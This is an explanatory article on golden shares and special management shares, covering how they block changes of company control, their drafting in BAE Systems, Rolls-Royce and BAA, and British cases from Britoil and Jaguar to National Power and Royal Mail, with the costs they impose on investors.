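# Golden shares and special management shares as tools for blocking changes of control

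## What a golden share is and how control of a company changes hands

A golden share, also called a special share, lets its holder block specified decisions or changes of ownership in a company, however many ordinary shares other people own. Often there is only one, with a face value of one pound or dollar. Governments made golden shares famous in the 1980s and 1990s, when they sold utilities, telephone companies and defence firms to private investors but wanted a say in who could buy them next. According to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a 2026 briefing by the European Corporate Governance Institute, Britain under Margaret Thatcher was a prominent early user, and much of western Europe followed. The idea returned in 2025, when the US government made a golden share in U.S. Steel a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel. Founders and trusts use similar shares,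 sometimes to protect a mission. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, has issued one to a trust, which can use it to elect a majority of the board.

Such a share works by overriding the ordinary rules about who decides what in a company.

### Shares, votes and the board

Merrow, a hypothetical listed company, runs ferries to a group of islands. It has 100 million ordinary shares trading at £5 each, so its market value is £500 million. Every ordinary share carries one vote and an equal claim on dividends. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes nearly all business decisions, including how much to borrow and which ships to buy.

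Merrow's charter is its founding document, called the articles of association in Britain and the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate whatever state they operate in. The charter sets out the rights of each class of share, a class being a group of shares with identical rights. One share, one vote is only the default. Britain's *Companies Act 2006* applies it unless the articles provide otherwise, and the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* (2024) allows classes with full, limited or no voting rights, and with almost any special right that the charter spells out. A company can therefore create a golden share under either legal system without a special statute.

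Shareholders make decisions by formal votes called resolutions. In Britain, an ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes cast, and a special resolution needs at least 75%. Delaware law often requires a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If owners of 70 million Merrow shares vote, an ordinary resolution needs the support of just over 35 million shares and a special resolution needs 52.5 million, while the Delaware rule would require just over 50 million. On the same turnout, anyone with more than 17.5 million shares has a blocking minority, which is a holding large enough to defeat a special resolution.

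### Five routes to control

The most familiar way to take control of a company is to buy its shares. A bidder makes an offer, and each shareholder decides alone whether to sell. The bid is called friendly if the target's board recommends it and hostile if the board does not, but the board owns few of the shares and cannot refuse on the shareholders' behalf. In Britain, the target's managers also may not act to frustrate an offer without its shareholders' consent (Slaughter and May, *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom*, 2026). The bidder needs more than 50% of the voting shares for its offer to succeed. The bidder's own shareholders usually have no say, since Britain stopped requiring listed bidders to hold a shareholder vote in 2024, except in reverse takeovers, where the target is broadly as large as the bidder.

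A merger replaces those individual choices with a collective decision that binds all shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* provisions, the board approves an agreement and the holders of a majority of the outstanding stock then adopt it. The agreement can turn every share into cash, including the shares of people who voted no. Shareholders need not meet if an offer made under such an agreement has already given the bidder enough stock to carry the vote. British bidders get a similar result from a scheme of arrangement, which needs 75% by value of the shares voted, a majority in number of the shareholders voting, and a court's approval.

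A buyer can also buy Merrow's ferries instead of its shares, which would leave the shareholders owning a company with money in the bank and no ships. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* provisions, a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets needs approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the outstanding stock. According to a guide to that phrase by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022, updated June 2026), the courts require that the assets be vital to the company's operation and that the sale be out of the ordinary and substantially affect the company's existence and purpose. The board can approve sales that don't meet this test without a shareholder vote. In Britain, the board of a listed company can now usually sell even a large division without one.

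Debt offers a less obvious version of the same route. Unless the charter says otherwise, a Delaware board can pledge the company's assets to a lender without asking shareholders, and the lender can take those assets if it isn't paid. Stream TV, an insolvent company, had a charter that required a vote of its Class B shareholders for any disposal of substantially all its assets or intellectual property, but its board agreed to hand the pledged assets to secured creditors without that vote. Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the company needed the shareholders' approval even though it was insolvent. Delaware's code now protects these rights less, because a charter clause that took effect in August 2023 or later covers such transfers to lenders only if it expressly says so.

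Replacing the directors costs far less than a bid. Shearman & Sterling's *Proportionality Between Ownership and Control in EU Listed Companies* (2007), a legal survey of 19 countries for the European Commission, found that most let a simple majority of shareholders dismiss a director. If 70 million Merrow shares are voted, an investment fund with 10 million could therefore take over the board without the sitting directors' agreement by persuading holders of about 25 million more to vote with it. In the United States, the directors can slow the fund down if the company has a staggered board, where only some seats come up for election each year.

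The last route to control is to issue new shares or change the charter. Merrow could issue 110 million new shares to one investor, who would then own 52% of the company without buying any from existing shareholders. Shearman & Sterling point out that countries differ on who must approve this. An American board can issue shares up to a limit in the charter, subject to stock exchange rules on large issues, while in other countries shareholders must approve an issue or delegate the power to the board for a time. Changing the charter takes a special resolution in Britain. In Delaware, the state code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to propose the change and a majority of the outstanding stock to approve it.

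### Power that nobody paid for

Merrow now issues one more share, a special share with a face value of £1. It pays no dividend and returns £1 to its owner if the company closes. It has no vote in ordinary business, but the charter forbids Merrow to merge or to sell its ferries without the special shareholder's written consent.

An investor would need just over 25 million ordinary shares, costing more than £125 million, to be sure of blocking a special resolution. The special shareholder gets an equally firm veto over the listed decisions for £1. This separation of power from money makes the share golden. According to Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), an economic study for the European Commission, the nominal value does not matter because the right has no relation to it. The separation also affects incentives. If a bidder proposes a merger at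 £7 a share, the ordinary shareholders stand to gain £200 million between them, while the special shareholder has no money at stake. That indifference to price is useful if the holder is guarding something other than money, but the ordinary shareholders lose the offered gain if the holder refuses.

Ordinary shareholders cannot vote away the special share's powers if the charter has made those powers class rights. A class right is attached to one class of shares and normally cannot change without that class's consent, and here the class has only one member. A clause that mentions only charter amendments may leave a gap in the protection, because a Delaware merger agreement can rewrite the charter of the company that survives the merger.

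Usage of the term varies. Antonaki (2019), in *Privatisations and golden shares*, uses it only for rights held by a public authority, and treats them as one kind of "priority share", a share with powers out of proportion to its owner's stake. Some state "golden shares" are not shares, because a government can give itself the same powers by statute without owning any of the company. The term is also used for private arrangements. *Mission Protection for Traditional Companies*, a lawyer's blog series on keeping a company to its mission, lists vetoes over charter changes, takeovers and bankruptcy filings as common examples. Companies can also agree to give a government such powers. In 2025 Austal, Australia's largest defence exporter, arranged for the national government to have information and veto rights over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary, and an option to buy that the government can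 exercise on a change of control.

### Dual-class stock, blocking minorities and investment screening

Three other devices can stop a takeover, and people often confuse them with golden shares.

Dual-class stock gives one group of shareholders more votes per share. If Merrow's founders held 10 million of its 100 million ordinary shares and each of those carried ten votes, they would cast 100 million of 190 million votes, or 53%, while owning a tenth of the shares. They could elect the board and pass or defeat ordinary resolutions, and they could use their votes on every subject put to shareholders. The holder of a typical golden share can only veto decisions on the subjects it lists. The founders would also still have £50 million at stake, so a good enough offer may tempt them. The distinction is less clear when a single share elects directors or carries a huge number of votes, which Delaware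 law permits.

A blocking minority, by contrast, comes from owning a lot of ordinary shares, and it works only on decisions that need more than a simple majority. Issuing new ordinary shares can also dilute a blocking minority, though it does not weaken a consent right. If Merrow issued 20 million new shares to others, the stake of an investor with 25.1 million shares would fall from 25.1% to 20.9%.

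Governments screen foreign investment under statutes that cover whole sectors of the economy, not through provisions in a company's charter. Such screening is now routine, and ECGI reports that 24 of the 27 EU member states had screening laws by the end of 2024. Governments notified 477 investments to the EU's cooperation system that year. Some regimes also cover domestic buyers, including Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, according to Slaughter and May. Chambers' *Do golden shares really protect control?* argues that this Act makes golden shares redundant in most circumstances. That seems right for a government worried about a hostile buyer, but much less so for anyone else. Screening starts with a transaction and serves national security, so it does not help a trust guarding a newspaper's independence, or islanders who fear that Merrow's existing owners will cut the winter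 service.

### Which right closes which route

Special rights come in four main types. An ownership ceiling bars anyone from holding or voting more than a stated percentage of the shares. A consent right requires the special shareholder's approval before a listed decision takes effect. A blocking vote gives the holder enough votes to defeat any resolution that needs more than a simple majority. The fourth type is a right to elect directors, which matters most when it covers a majority of the board.

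| Special right | Buying shares | Merger | Sale of business or key assets | Replacing directors | Charter change or new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership ceiling | Closed above the ceiling | Closed if the buyer would end up holding the shares | Open | Open | New shares closed above the ceiling; charter change open |
| Consent right | Closed only if it covers shareholdings | Closed if listed | Closed if listed | Usually open | Closed if listed |
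| Blocking vote | Open | Closed where a supermajority is necessary | Usually open | Open | Charter change closed in Britain; new shares often open |
| Right to elect a board majority | Open, but the shares do not bring the board | Closed where the board must propose it | Closed while the board refuses | Closed for those seats | Closed where the board must propose it |

No single right in the table blocks every route to control. If Merrow had only a 15% ownership ceiling, a rival could still buy the ferries from a willing board, and the ceiling would then protect an empty company. Unless the clause containing the ceiling is itself a class right, shareholders with 75% of the votes can also delete it and let a bidder in the same day. A consent right over mergers and asset sales has the opposite weakness, because a bidder can buy 51 million shares on the market without any decision from the company.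 Drafters who want a solid barrier therefore combine rights.

### Control and purpose

All five routes concern who holds power over Merrow, which is separate from what the company does with its ships. Oxera's classification similarly separates special rights that govern who may own a company from those that affect management's decisions.

Say Merrow's charter commits it to sailing to the islands all year round. A foreign shipping group might buy the whole company and keep every sailing, so that control changes but the purpose survives. Alternatively, with no takeover at all, the existing shareholders could vote to delete the commitment after two expensive winters, or the board could read it loosely and cut the timetable. An ownership ceiling would block the takeover, which did no harm to the purpose, but would not stop the shareholders or the board from abandoning that purpose. The law also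 treats a change of purpose as ordinary business. In Delaware, a company can change its "powers and purposes" through a charter amendment, by the same vote it would need to change most other clauses.

Ownership affects a company's purpose, because a new majority owner can normally pick a new board, and a bidder who pays a large premium will want to earn it back. But for a holder who cares about the winter sailings, a better fit is a right to consent before Merrow deletes the clause or withdraws a route. Oxera reached a similar view about privatised utilities, where it thought public policy might justify a say over particular decisions but gave little support to blocking takeovers outright.

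However carefully they are drafted, consent rights of this kind only let the special shareholder block decisions. It can stop Merrow from selling a ship but cannot make it buy one. If the directors let the fleet age until the winter crossings are no longer safe, they may never take a decision that needs anyone's consent. Only the right to choose the directors can address such neglect, and the result then depends on the people chosen and on whoever chooses them.

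## How Britain's special shares cap ownership and require consent

When British ministers sold state companies in the 1980s, they gave up the votes attached to the ordinary shares but still wanted to be able to block certain buyers. Oxera lists blocking hostile takeovers as a prominent motive for keeping special rights. In January 1985 an MP asked Norman Tebbit, the trade and industry secretary, how he knew that British Aerospace would not come under foreign control once the state had sold its stake. According to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, Tebbit replied that the company's articles limited foreign shareholdings and required British directors. The government would also keep a special share so that nobody could amend those provisions without its consent.

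The articles bind every shareholder, whereas a promise from the first buyers would not have bound anyone who later bought their shares. But 75% of the votes can change the articles, so ministers needed both a rule in the articles and a special share to protect it. They could insist on both because the state still controlled the company before the sale. For the airport operator BAA, the Airports Act 1986 also gave the minister power to approve the new company's articles with or without modifications, according to *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, a European Commission notice about the company. Every special share listed in Hansard (1996) had a nominal value of £1.

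### Who holds the share, and how it locks the other articles

BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) are a good example of how special shares are drafted. Only the business secretary, a successor in that office or a nominee may hold the special share in the company, formerly British Aerospace, so a bidder can't buy it. The minister may attend shareholders' meetings and speak on business that concerns the special share, but can't vote. If the company is wound up, the minister gets £1 back ahead of all other shareholders and nothing more.

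The most important clause lists several other articles, including the limit on foreign shareholdings and the rules on directors' citizenship. Amending or removing a listed article, or altering its effect, counts as varying the special share's own rights and needs the minister's written consent. Without that wording, the minister's power to block such changes would be doubtful, because a limit on foreign shareholdings restricts other people's shares and isn't obviously a right of the special share.

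The words about altering an article's effect cover indirect changes. Shareholders might keep the foreign ownership limit but redefine "United Kingdom" so that the limit applied to nobody, which is apparently why BAE's list includes that definition. The articles of the engine maker Rolls-Royce (2022) are less strict about definitions. The company must tell the minister about a proposed change, and the minister then has 20 business days to object that it would harm the special share's rights. If the minister does not reply in time, the company can go ahead, whereas for the other protected articles a lack of reply counts as refusal.

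Both companies can also relax the rules more quickly, because the board can make regulations, with the minister's approval, that suspend or modify the protected articles without a shareholder vote. These regulations cannot lower the limit for a foreign holder below 15%, which protects investors who bought on the understanding that they could hold that much.

### Counting holders, removing votes and forcing a sale

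An ownership ceiling is hard to enforce because investors can act together. If the ceiling is 15%, four investors can each stay within it and still control the company by voting their combined 60% together. A drafter therefore has to apply the ceiling to the combined holdings of investors who have agreed to act together, as well as to each registered shareholder.

BAE does this by defining an "interest" in a share very broadly. Anyone who has a right under an agreement to influence how another person votes or sells a share has an interest in that share. The agreement can be informal, and it need not be legally binding if the undertakings or expectations are mutual. If one foreign fund holds 12% of the votes, another holds 6%, and they agree to vote together, each has an interest in the other's shares, so both are counted as holding 18% and exceed the ceiling.

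BAE's ceiling applies only to foreign persons, so the articles must define who is foreign. A company counts as foreign if it is incorporated or run abroad. A British company also counts if foreigners make up a third of its directors or hold more than 30% of its votes, so a foreign bidder cannot avoid the ceiling just by registering a subsidiary in London. The articles exempt holders who are unlikely to seek control, such as British pension schemes, charities and clearing houses, and give underwriters three months to sell shares they have had to buy.

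Enforcement starts when someone applies to go on the share register. The applicant must declare whether any foreign person has an interest in the shares, and the board must refuse to register a transfer that would put a foreign person over the 15% ceiling. If a holder is already over it, the board must serve a notice requiring the sale of the excess within 21 days, or longer if the directors think that reasonable. The shares covered by the notice lose their votes on the day it is served, so the holder can't use them to elect a new board before the sale. If the holder doesn't sell in time, the directors must sell the shares at the best price they can reasonably get and pay the holder the proceeds without interest.

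The directors need only believe that someone has broken the ceiling. They don't have to give reasons, and their decision is not "open to challenge on any ground whatsoever". If reasonable enquiries fail to show whether a person has an interest in some shares, the board can pass a resolution saying so, and the articles then treat the person as having one. A court might still intervene if directors acted in bad faith, but an honest mistake would be hard to contest.

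The special share keeps the ownership cap in the company's articles, but the directors investigate possible breaches and serve the notices, without the minister's involvement. A board that welcomed a particular foreign investor would still have a duty to act, but it might not look very hard for a secret agreement.

### Consent to sales and winding-up

The Rolls-Royce articles also restrict sales of the business, which a cap on shareholdings does not prevent. The board needs the minister's prior written consent to sell all or a material part of the group's assets, or to ask shareholders to approve such a sale. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25% of net asset value or of average pre-tax profits over the last three financial years, or if its sale price is at least 25% of net asset value. The company must add connected sales together, so it can't avoid the test by selling a division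 in parts.

The same 25% test applies separately to the nuclear business, which makes propulsion units for submarines. If that business had net assets of £400 million in a group with £10 billion, a £100 million sale from it would need consent, even though it would be only 1% of the group. The articles also count it as a disposal if a subsidiary issues so many new shares to an outsider that Rolls-Royce loses control of it. For a nuclear subsidiary, the test then uses the whole value of Rolls-Royce's interest, even if the company keeps part of it. The minister can have the auditors settle any dispute about values.

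Voluntary winding-up also needs consent, because shareholders could otherwise vote to close the company and let a liquidator sell the assets. But Rolls-Royce can sell a fifth of the group without consent, and it does not need consent to close a factory, because a closure is not a disposal.

BAE's special share clause contains no equivalent consent right over sales or winding-up. The British state has a stronger hold on Rolls-Royce's assets than on BAE's, although the two companies are often mentioned together as defence firms with golden shares.

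### BAA's airports

BAA combined consent rights with an ownership cap that was stricter than BAE's because it applied to investors of any nationality. No one could acquire more than 15% of the voting shares, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in its summary of BAA's articles. The transport secretary held the special share and could transfer it only to another minister, according to the Law Gazette's *Golden shares*.

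A construction group that wanted Gatwick, for example, could not have bid for BAA as a whole, because the ceiling would have stopped it at 15%. It could have offered BAA's board a good price for the airport alone, but Travel Weekly reported that BAA needed the minister's consent to sell Heathrow, Gatwick or Stansted. The articles also required consent for BAA to give up control of the subsidiary that ran the airport, or for shareholders to close BAA and divide the proceeds.

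The ownership ceiling made it very hard for a single buyer to take control, though shareholders below it could still vote for new directors. It had little effect on existing investors. BAA's largest shareholder held only 5% when the company lost its special share, after the EU court ruled against these provisions in 2003.

### Foreign limits at British Aerospace

Unlike BAA's articles, British Aerospace's restricted only foreign shareholders, because ministers would not have worried very much about a purchase by a British engineering group. In 1985 the limit was 15% for all foreign shareholders combined. A combined limit is awkward for a listed company, because once foreigners hold the maximum, even a small purchase by another foreign investor breaks the rule.

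Ministers later loosened the limit on total foreign ownership, which stood at 49.5% by 2002. In March of that year the trade secretary agreed to remove it, BAE Systems (2002) told investors. The 15% limit for any single foreign holder, or group of foreign holders acting together, stayed. In principle, foreigners could now own all of BAE if enough of them held shares independently of each other.

Tebbit told Parliament that British Aerospace's directors had to be British citizens. The 2002 agreement changed the requirement for executives and ended the government's power to have its own director on the board. The present BAE Systems articles still contain citizenship requirements, which cover board seats, quorums, signatures on written resolutions and committee majorities. Without the additional rules, a board that met the citizenship requirement could leave major decisions to a committee of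 foreign directors.

The same £1 share stayed in place through all of these changes, because a minister who no longer wants a restriction can agree to drop it.

### Votes that a bid switches on

The special shares in the oil producers Britoil and Enterprise Oil relied on extra votes rather than a permanent ceiling on ownership. If someone bid for control, each company's special share gained enough votes for the government to outvote the other shareholders at a general meeting. Both companies were among the twelve that Norman Lamont, a Treasury minister, listed for Parliament in Hansard (1987).

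Under this arrangement, a buyer of Merrow, the ferry company from the previous section, could acquire 60 million of the 100 million shares and become entitled to 60% of any dividend, but still lose a vote to the owner of one share. A bidder therefore has reason to ask for the government's approval before spending the money. Ministers also have more to do than under a ceiling, which blocks a purchase automatically, because special votes work only if a minister decides to cast them against the new owner.

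### Temporary and permanent shares

Some special shares were meant to protect a company only for its first few years after privatisation. Hansard (1995) lists 30 companies in which the government held special shares that January. Fourteen of these shares had an expiry date. Twelve were in the regional electricity companies of England and Wales, sold in 1990, and expired together on 31 March 1995. The other two, both in the British Technology Group, ran to March 1997. The remaining 16, including those in British Aerospace, Rolls-Royce, BAA and British Telecom, had no expiry date.

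Investors can know when a company will become open to bids only if its special share has an expiry date. For shares without one, ministers were reluctant to give guidance. Sir George Young, who gave Parliament the 1995 list, said that it was not possible to define in advance when the government would exercise its rights.

The fullest official count dates from November 1998, when Geoffrey Robinson, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that the government had issued 51 golden shares in privatisations and still held 20, according to Hansard (1998). Most of the temporary ones had expired. Seventeen of the remaining 20 had no time limit, although the government could redeem its share in British Energy, which ran nuclear power stations, after September 2006. The share in AEA Technology was due to expire in September 1999, and those in the naval dockyards at Devonport and Rosyth were to last until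 nuclear works there were complete.

These labels are a poor guide to how long a share lasts. The two dockyard shares have a built-in end but still exist 28 years later. A share without a time limit need not be permanent, because the holder can usually give it up. The business secretary can require BAE to redeem its special share for £1 at any time, or to convert it into one ordinary share, and can also require Rolls-Royce to redeem its special share.

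### The shares Britain still holds

By 2003 the list was much shorter. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* named eight other companies that still had a golden share, including the defence firms, National Grid Transco and two Scottish electricity companies. Recent company and government documents show at least 11 special shares, and departments not covered here may hold others.

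| Company | Holder | Main terms | Latest date confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Business secretary | 15% limit for any foreign person or group; citizenship rules for directors | May 2025 |
| Rolls-Royce | Business secretary or another minister | Protected articles on UK control and directors' nationality; consent to winding-up and to large disposals | November 2025 |
| Devonport and Rosyth dockyards; three QinetiQ companies; BAE Systems Marine (Holdings); Exolum Pipeline System | Defence secretary | Rights vary, and cover ownership, influence and control, and company officers | March 2026 |
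| Post Office | Government | Right to attend and speak at meetings, without a vote; company cannot redeem the share without the holder's consent | March 2025 |
| Postal Services Holding Company | Government | Holder may redeem at any time; company in liquidation | March 2025 |

*Voting Rights and Capital* (Rolls-Royce, 2025) confirms that the company's special share was still in issue on 30 November 2025. The Ministry of Defence's accounts (2026) list the seven defence shares and describe their voting rights as available only in "specific and limited circumstances". Shares whose votes stay dormant until a particular event occurs are therefore still in use, although the oil companies that had them no longer exist.

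At least six of the 11 were created after the 1998 count, including the three in QinetiQ, a defence research group. They can't all be meant to prevent takeovers. The Post Office has no private shareholders who could sell it to a bidder, but the government created a special share in it in 2012, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Annual report and accounts 2024-25* (2025).

Ministers also use contracts to protect things that an ownership cap cannot. UK Government Investments' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records that when EP Group bought Royal Mail, the government obtained legally binding undertakings on the universal postal service, the company's headquarters and tax residence, and its commitments to the workforce. These undertakings bind the new owner after the government has allowed a change of control.

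## When Britain used its special shares, and what such shares cost investors

British ministers rarely exercised the rights attached to their special shares. In February 2000 a Treasury minister listed 25 companies in which the government still held a special share, according to Hansard (2000). The minister knew of only three uses in the past year, and in each case a company had asked for consent to restructure. The previous summer, The Independent's *Outlook* (1999) reported that the Treasury at first struggled to remember how many special shares it owned.

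Takeovers forced harder choices. Four of them between 1987 and 2024 drew four different responses from ministers.

### BP and Britoil, 1987–88

The special share in Britoil, a Glasgow-based oil producer, gained extra votes during a bid. In December 1987 the Treasury said it would use the share to keep BP from taking control (NZPA-Reuter, *B.P. bid rejected*). Thatcher (1988) repeated that intention in a January letter to Neil Kinnock, the opposition leader, but limited it to "present circumstances".

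BP kept buying Britoil shares because the special share did not limit its stake. According to Hansard (1988), the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, told Parliament on 1 February that the American oil company Atlantic Richfield had agreed to sell BP its 24% stake. Added to the 29.8% BP already held, this would give it nearly 54%. Labour MPs reminded Lawson that in 1982, as energy secretary, he had called the special share a "formidable deterrent" to anyone trying to take over Britoil. He replied that he had promised only to deter buyers the government considered unacceptable, and that whether BP was acceptable would depend on talks.

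By 23 February BP owned about 80% of Britoil, and Lawson announced a settlement (Hansard, 1988). BP planned to spend £300–325 million a year on exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million for the two companies in 1988. It promised to run their combined British oil and gas fields from Glasgow, to move at least 50 senior or technical staff to Scotland, and not to let total employment in Glasgow and Aberdeen fall because of the takeover. The government also gained a say in choosing Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors. In return, it agreed not to use the special share's powers as long as BP kept its commitments.

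Lawson said the government could use the share to replace Britoil's entire board if BP broke its promises. That was a serious threat, but the new directors would still have been running a company that BP owned. Labour's John Smith called the deal a "pathetic exercise in window dressing", and another Labour MP, Tam Dalyell, pointed out that BP had said only that it "expects" to increase its support for university research.

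The government obtained concessions through its special share, but Britoil lost its independence. The government later defended the outcome, saying that estimates of the reserves in Britoil's producing fields had risen by an average of 24.5% and that exploration had increased significantly, McGregor reported in the Herald. Parliament's Energy Committee was more critical.

### Ford and Jaguar, 1989

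Jaguar's special share protected a rule that no investor could own more than 15% of the company. According to Hansard (1986), the share was meant to shield the carmaker from unwelcome bids in its early years as an independent company, and it was due to end on 31 December 1990. By the autumn of 1989, Ford and General Motors were both building stakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*. Prokesch (1989) wrote in *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* that Jaguar's chairman, Sir John Egan, preferred General Motors, which wanted a large stake but not the whole company.

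On 31 October the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told Parliament that he would agree to remove the ceiling if 75% of the shareholders' votes supported the change. Hansard (1989) records that he informed Jaguar's management without consulting it. According to *Britain Eases Curb On Jaguar* (Prokesch, 1989), the announcement surprised the company and opened the way to a full bidding contest. Within three days Ford announced that it had agreed to buy Jaguar for nearly $2.4 billion.

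Ridley gave up the veto without asking for anything in return. When Labour's Bryan Gould asked why he had not used it to get assurances from the bidders, Ridley said that the board should decide how to protect the company. He added that the share would expire in 14 months, leaving him no hold over a bidder, and that it had never given ministers control over where Jaguar built its cars or did its research. But Britoil's share had not given Lawson control over exploration budgets either, and he had still bargained over them. The expiry date weakened Ridley's position, though he plainly did not want to bargain anyway.

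His waiver left one other obstacle, because holders of just over 25% of the votes cast could still have kept the ceiling in place. They had little reason to do so with a rich bidder waiting.

### Southern Company and National Power, 1996

National Power, which generated about a quarter of Britain's electricity, also had a 15% ownership ceiling, and its special share had no expiry date. On 16 April 1996 Southern Company, an American utility, said it was considering combining with National Power. It already owned South Western Electricity, a regional supplier it had bought for £1.1 billion the year before. National Power's shares rose to 578p, which valued the company at £8.3 billion, The Independent reported. Investors expected an offer of at least 650p a share. They thought the government might use its veto to extract concessions but would leave the final decision to shareholders, according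 to another report in The Independent.

On 2 May 1996 the trade secretary, Ian Lang, kept the special shares in both National Power and its rival PowerGen because electricity generation was not yet fully competitive. The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators* reported that analysts could not understand his reasoning, and that he seemed to be ruling out all bidders, even those with no other interest in British electricity. It also reported that Southern Company had held talks about selling some power stations to ease competition worries, but that Lang refused to meet its executives. In *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996), Southern accepted that the decision blocked its plan.

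This was a complete veto, which Lang imposed simply by declining to give up the special share. The electricity regulator had warned two days earlier that he would oppose the deal because Southern owned a regional supplier, so a competition inquiry might also have blocked it, but only after hearing Southern's case. Two years later, according to The Herald's *Power company generates more takeover talk*, the share still made any bid for National Power politically difficult.

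Ridley and Lang held nearly identical rights over a 15% ceiling, but a bidder could not have predicted either decision from the articles of association, because each depended on what the minister wanted. In Britoil's case, the government's position changed within weeks as BP's stake grew.

### EP Group and Royal Mail, 2024–25

The state had no special share in Royal Mail when EP Group, controlled by the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský, agreed in May 2024 to buy its parent company for 370p a share, or about £3.6 billion. ABC News' *UK government approves $4.6-billion takeover of Royal Mail by a Czech billionaire* reported that the deal needed approval under national security law. The government cleared it that December, after EP had signed undertakings that included creating a special share. The remaining regulatory conditions were not met until April 2025, according to Kalia and Monnappa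 (2025), in *Billionaire Kretinsky secures regulatory approval for Royal Mail takeover bid*.

The share's powers are narrow. EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024) describes a non-voting £1 share whose holder must consent before Royal Mail moves its headquarters, centre of operations or tax residence out of Britain. The holder must also consent to changes in the share's terms. But these rights lapse if Royal Mail's board reasonably decides, after independent advice, that new British taxes are harming the company and treating it unfairly compared with its competitors. Royal Mail can then redeem the share. Outsiders who do business with the company do not have to check whether it has obtained the minister's consent.

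The deed gives the government no power to approve major changes of ownership, though BBC News' *Royal Mail takeover by Czech billionaire approved* and ABC News reported that the special share would. EP must keep control of Royal Mail for three years and notify the business secretary before signing a sale. If it sells within five years, the buyer must take on the undertakings for the rest of that period. The Department for Business and Trade's *Royal Mail remains based in UK in deal to bolster key services* also mentions only notification of a sale. Unlike these contractual undertakings, the special share binds every future owner.

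Most of what the government gained is in the contract. For five years, with some exceptions, EP cannot take money out of Royal Mail unless the postal company's net debt is at most twice its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and its delivery performance is at least as good as in 2023–24. EP must also keep Royal Mail as the provider of the universal postal service for as long as it controls the company. The minister can ask a court to enforce these promises and can have an accountancy firm monitor them at EP's expense. Their main weakness is that some of them expire, as ITV News noted in its headline, *Takeover of Royal Mail cleared by Government in return for time-limited promises* (2024).

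The existing special share in Britoil gave ministers the power to bargain for promises. Royal Mail's new share was itself one of the promises, and the government's bargaining power in that case probably came from EP's need for clearance. The deed describes the commitments as voluntary, but EP had good reason to offer them while it was waiting for approval.

### Bids that nobody made

These episodes don't show how often special shares worked, because a company that expects a refusal may never bid. The best evidence on bids that were never made comes from 1995, when the government's special shares ended in 12 regional electricity companies and nine of the ten water companies of England and Wales. Those shares had protected 15% ownership limits for about five years.

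Oxera found that buyers moved quickly. Within two years, all but one of the 12 electricity companies had merged or agreed to a takeover, mostly with foreign buyers. The first bid for a water company came two months after its special share ended. Industry conditions at the time may have attracted some buyers, and others may have been waiting for an expiry date they had known about for years. Even so, the ceilings probably made some difference, although ministers had not needed to refuse a bid for any of the 12.

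A special share can therefore be very effective without anyone using it. But it may also go unused because no one wants to buy the company, so its record of use doesn't show whether it had any effect.

### Why ministers turned to legislation

A government cannot put a special share into a private company without the shareholders' agreement. In October 1987 the government sold its remaining stake in BP and, with BP's agreement, kept no special share, according to Treasury papers published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. When the Kuwait Investment Office then built up a large holding, ministers had no veto and relied on assurances that Kuwait did not want control. In a letter to Kinnock, Thatcher named the Fair Trading Act (then the merger law) and the Industry Act as the powers available if the Kuwait Investment Office made a full bid. By April 1988 one minister thought the existing stake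 raised questions of public interest, according to a letter in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1988) archive.

The old special shares also became harder to rely on because many expired and the EU court's 2003 ruling against BAA's arrangements put others in legal doubt. But after reviewing Chinese investment in the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, the government announced that it would take a special share in all future nuclear building projects, according to The Construction Index's *Government to take golden share in future nuclear new build projects* (2016). It also planned wider national security checks on the ownership of critical infrastructure.

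The National Security and Investment Act 2021 then gave ministers a general power over acquisitions that might threaten national security. They can examine purchases of companies or assets, impose conditions, and block a deal or order the parties to undo it. In specified sensitive sectors, a buyer must get clearance before taking more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and a deal that goes ahead without clearance has no legal effect.

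For a government, the Act has clear advantages over a special share. The power covers companies that were never state-owned, does not expire, and applies to sales of key assets as well as shares. Ministers selling a company also don't have to predict which buyers they will object to 20 years later. But the Act gives them no general right to protect postal deliveries or a company's tax residence, so they still needed a contract and a special share for Royal Mail.

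### What a blocked bid costs

The most obvious cost to investors is the premium that a bidder would have paid, such as the £2 a share offered for Merrow, the hypothetical ferry company. Before any bidder appears, if investors see a one-in-ten chance of such a bid, the veto takes only about 20p off the value of each share.

National Power's share price gives a rough idea of the cost to investors. The shares fell 32p to 527p on Lang's decision, which took about £460 million off the company's value. If a successful bid would have paid 650p, shareholders missed out on 123p a share, or almost £1.8 billion. The 32p fall was only about a quarter of that 123p, which suggests that investors put the chance of a successful bid at about one in four just before the announcement. This estimate assumes that the whole fall came from the lost bid and that the shares were worth 527p without one.

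The state may bear some of this cost instead of current shareholders. Investors who know about an ownership ceiling when a company is privatised should pay less for the shares, so the state receives less from the sale. If a minister later gives up the ceiling for nothing, as Ridley did, the shareholders at the time receive a gain that the state could have charged for at privatisation.

### Evidence on value and performance

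The largest estimate of the cost to investors comes from Boardman and Laurin (2000), as summarised by Oxera. They studied 99 companies in several countries that were privatised through share sales between 1980 and 1995, and measured investors' returns over the first three years. After allowing for differences in country, industry, size of the share sale and remaining state ownership, they found that a golden share reduced the return by 53 to 62 percentage points. They attributed this to the incomplete transfer of control and to uncertainty about how governments would use their powers.

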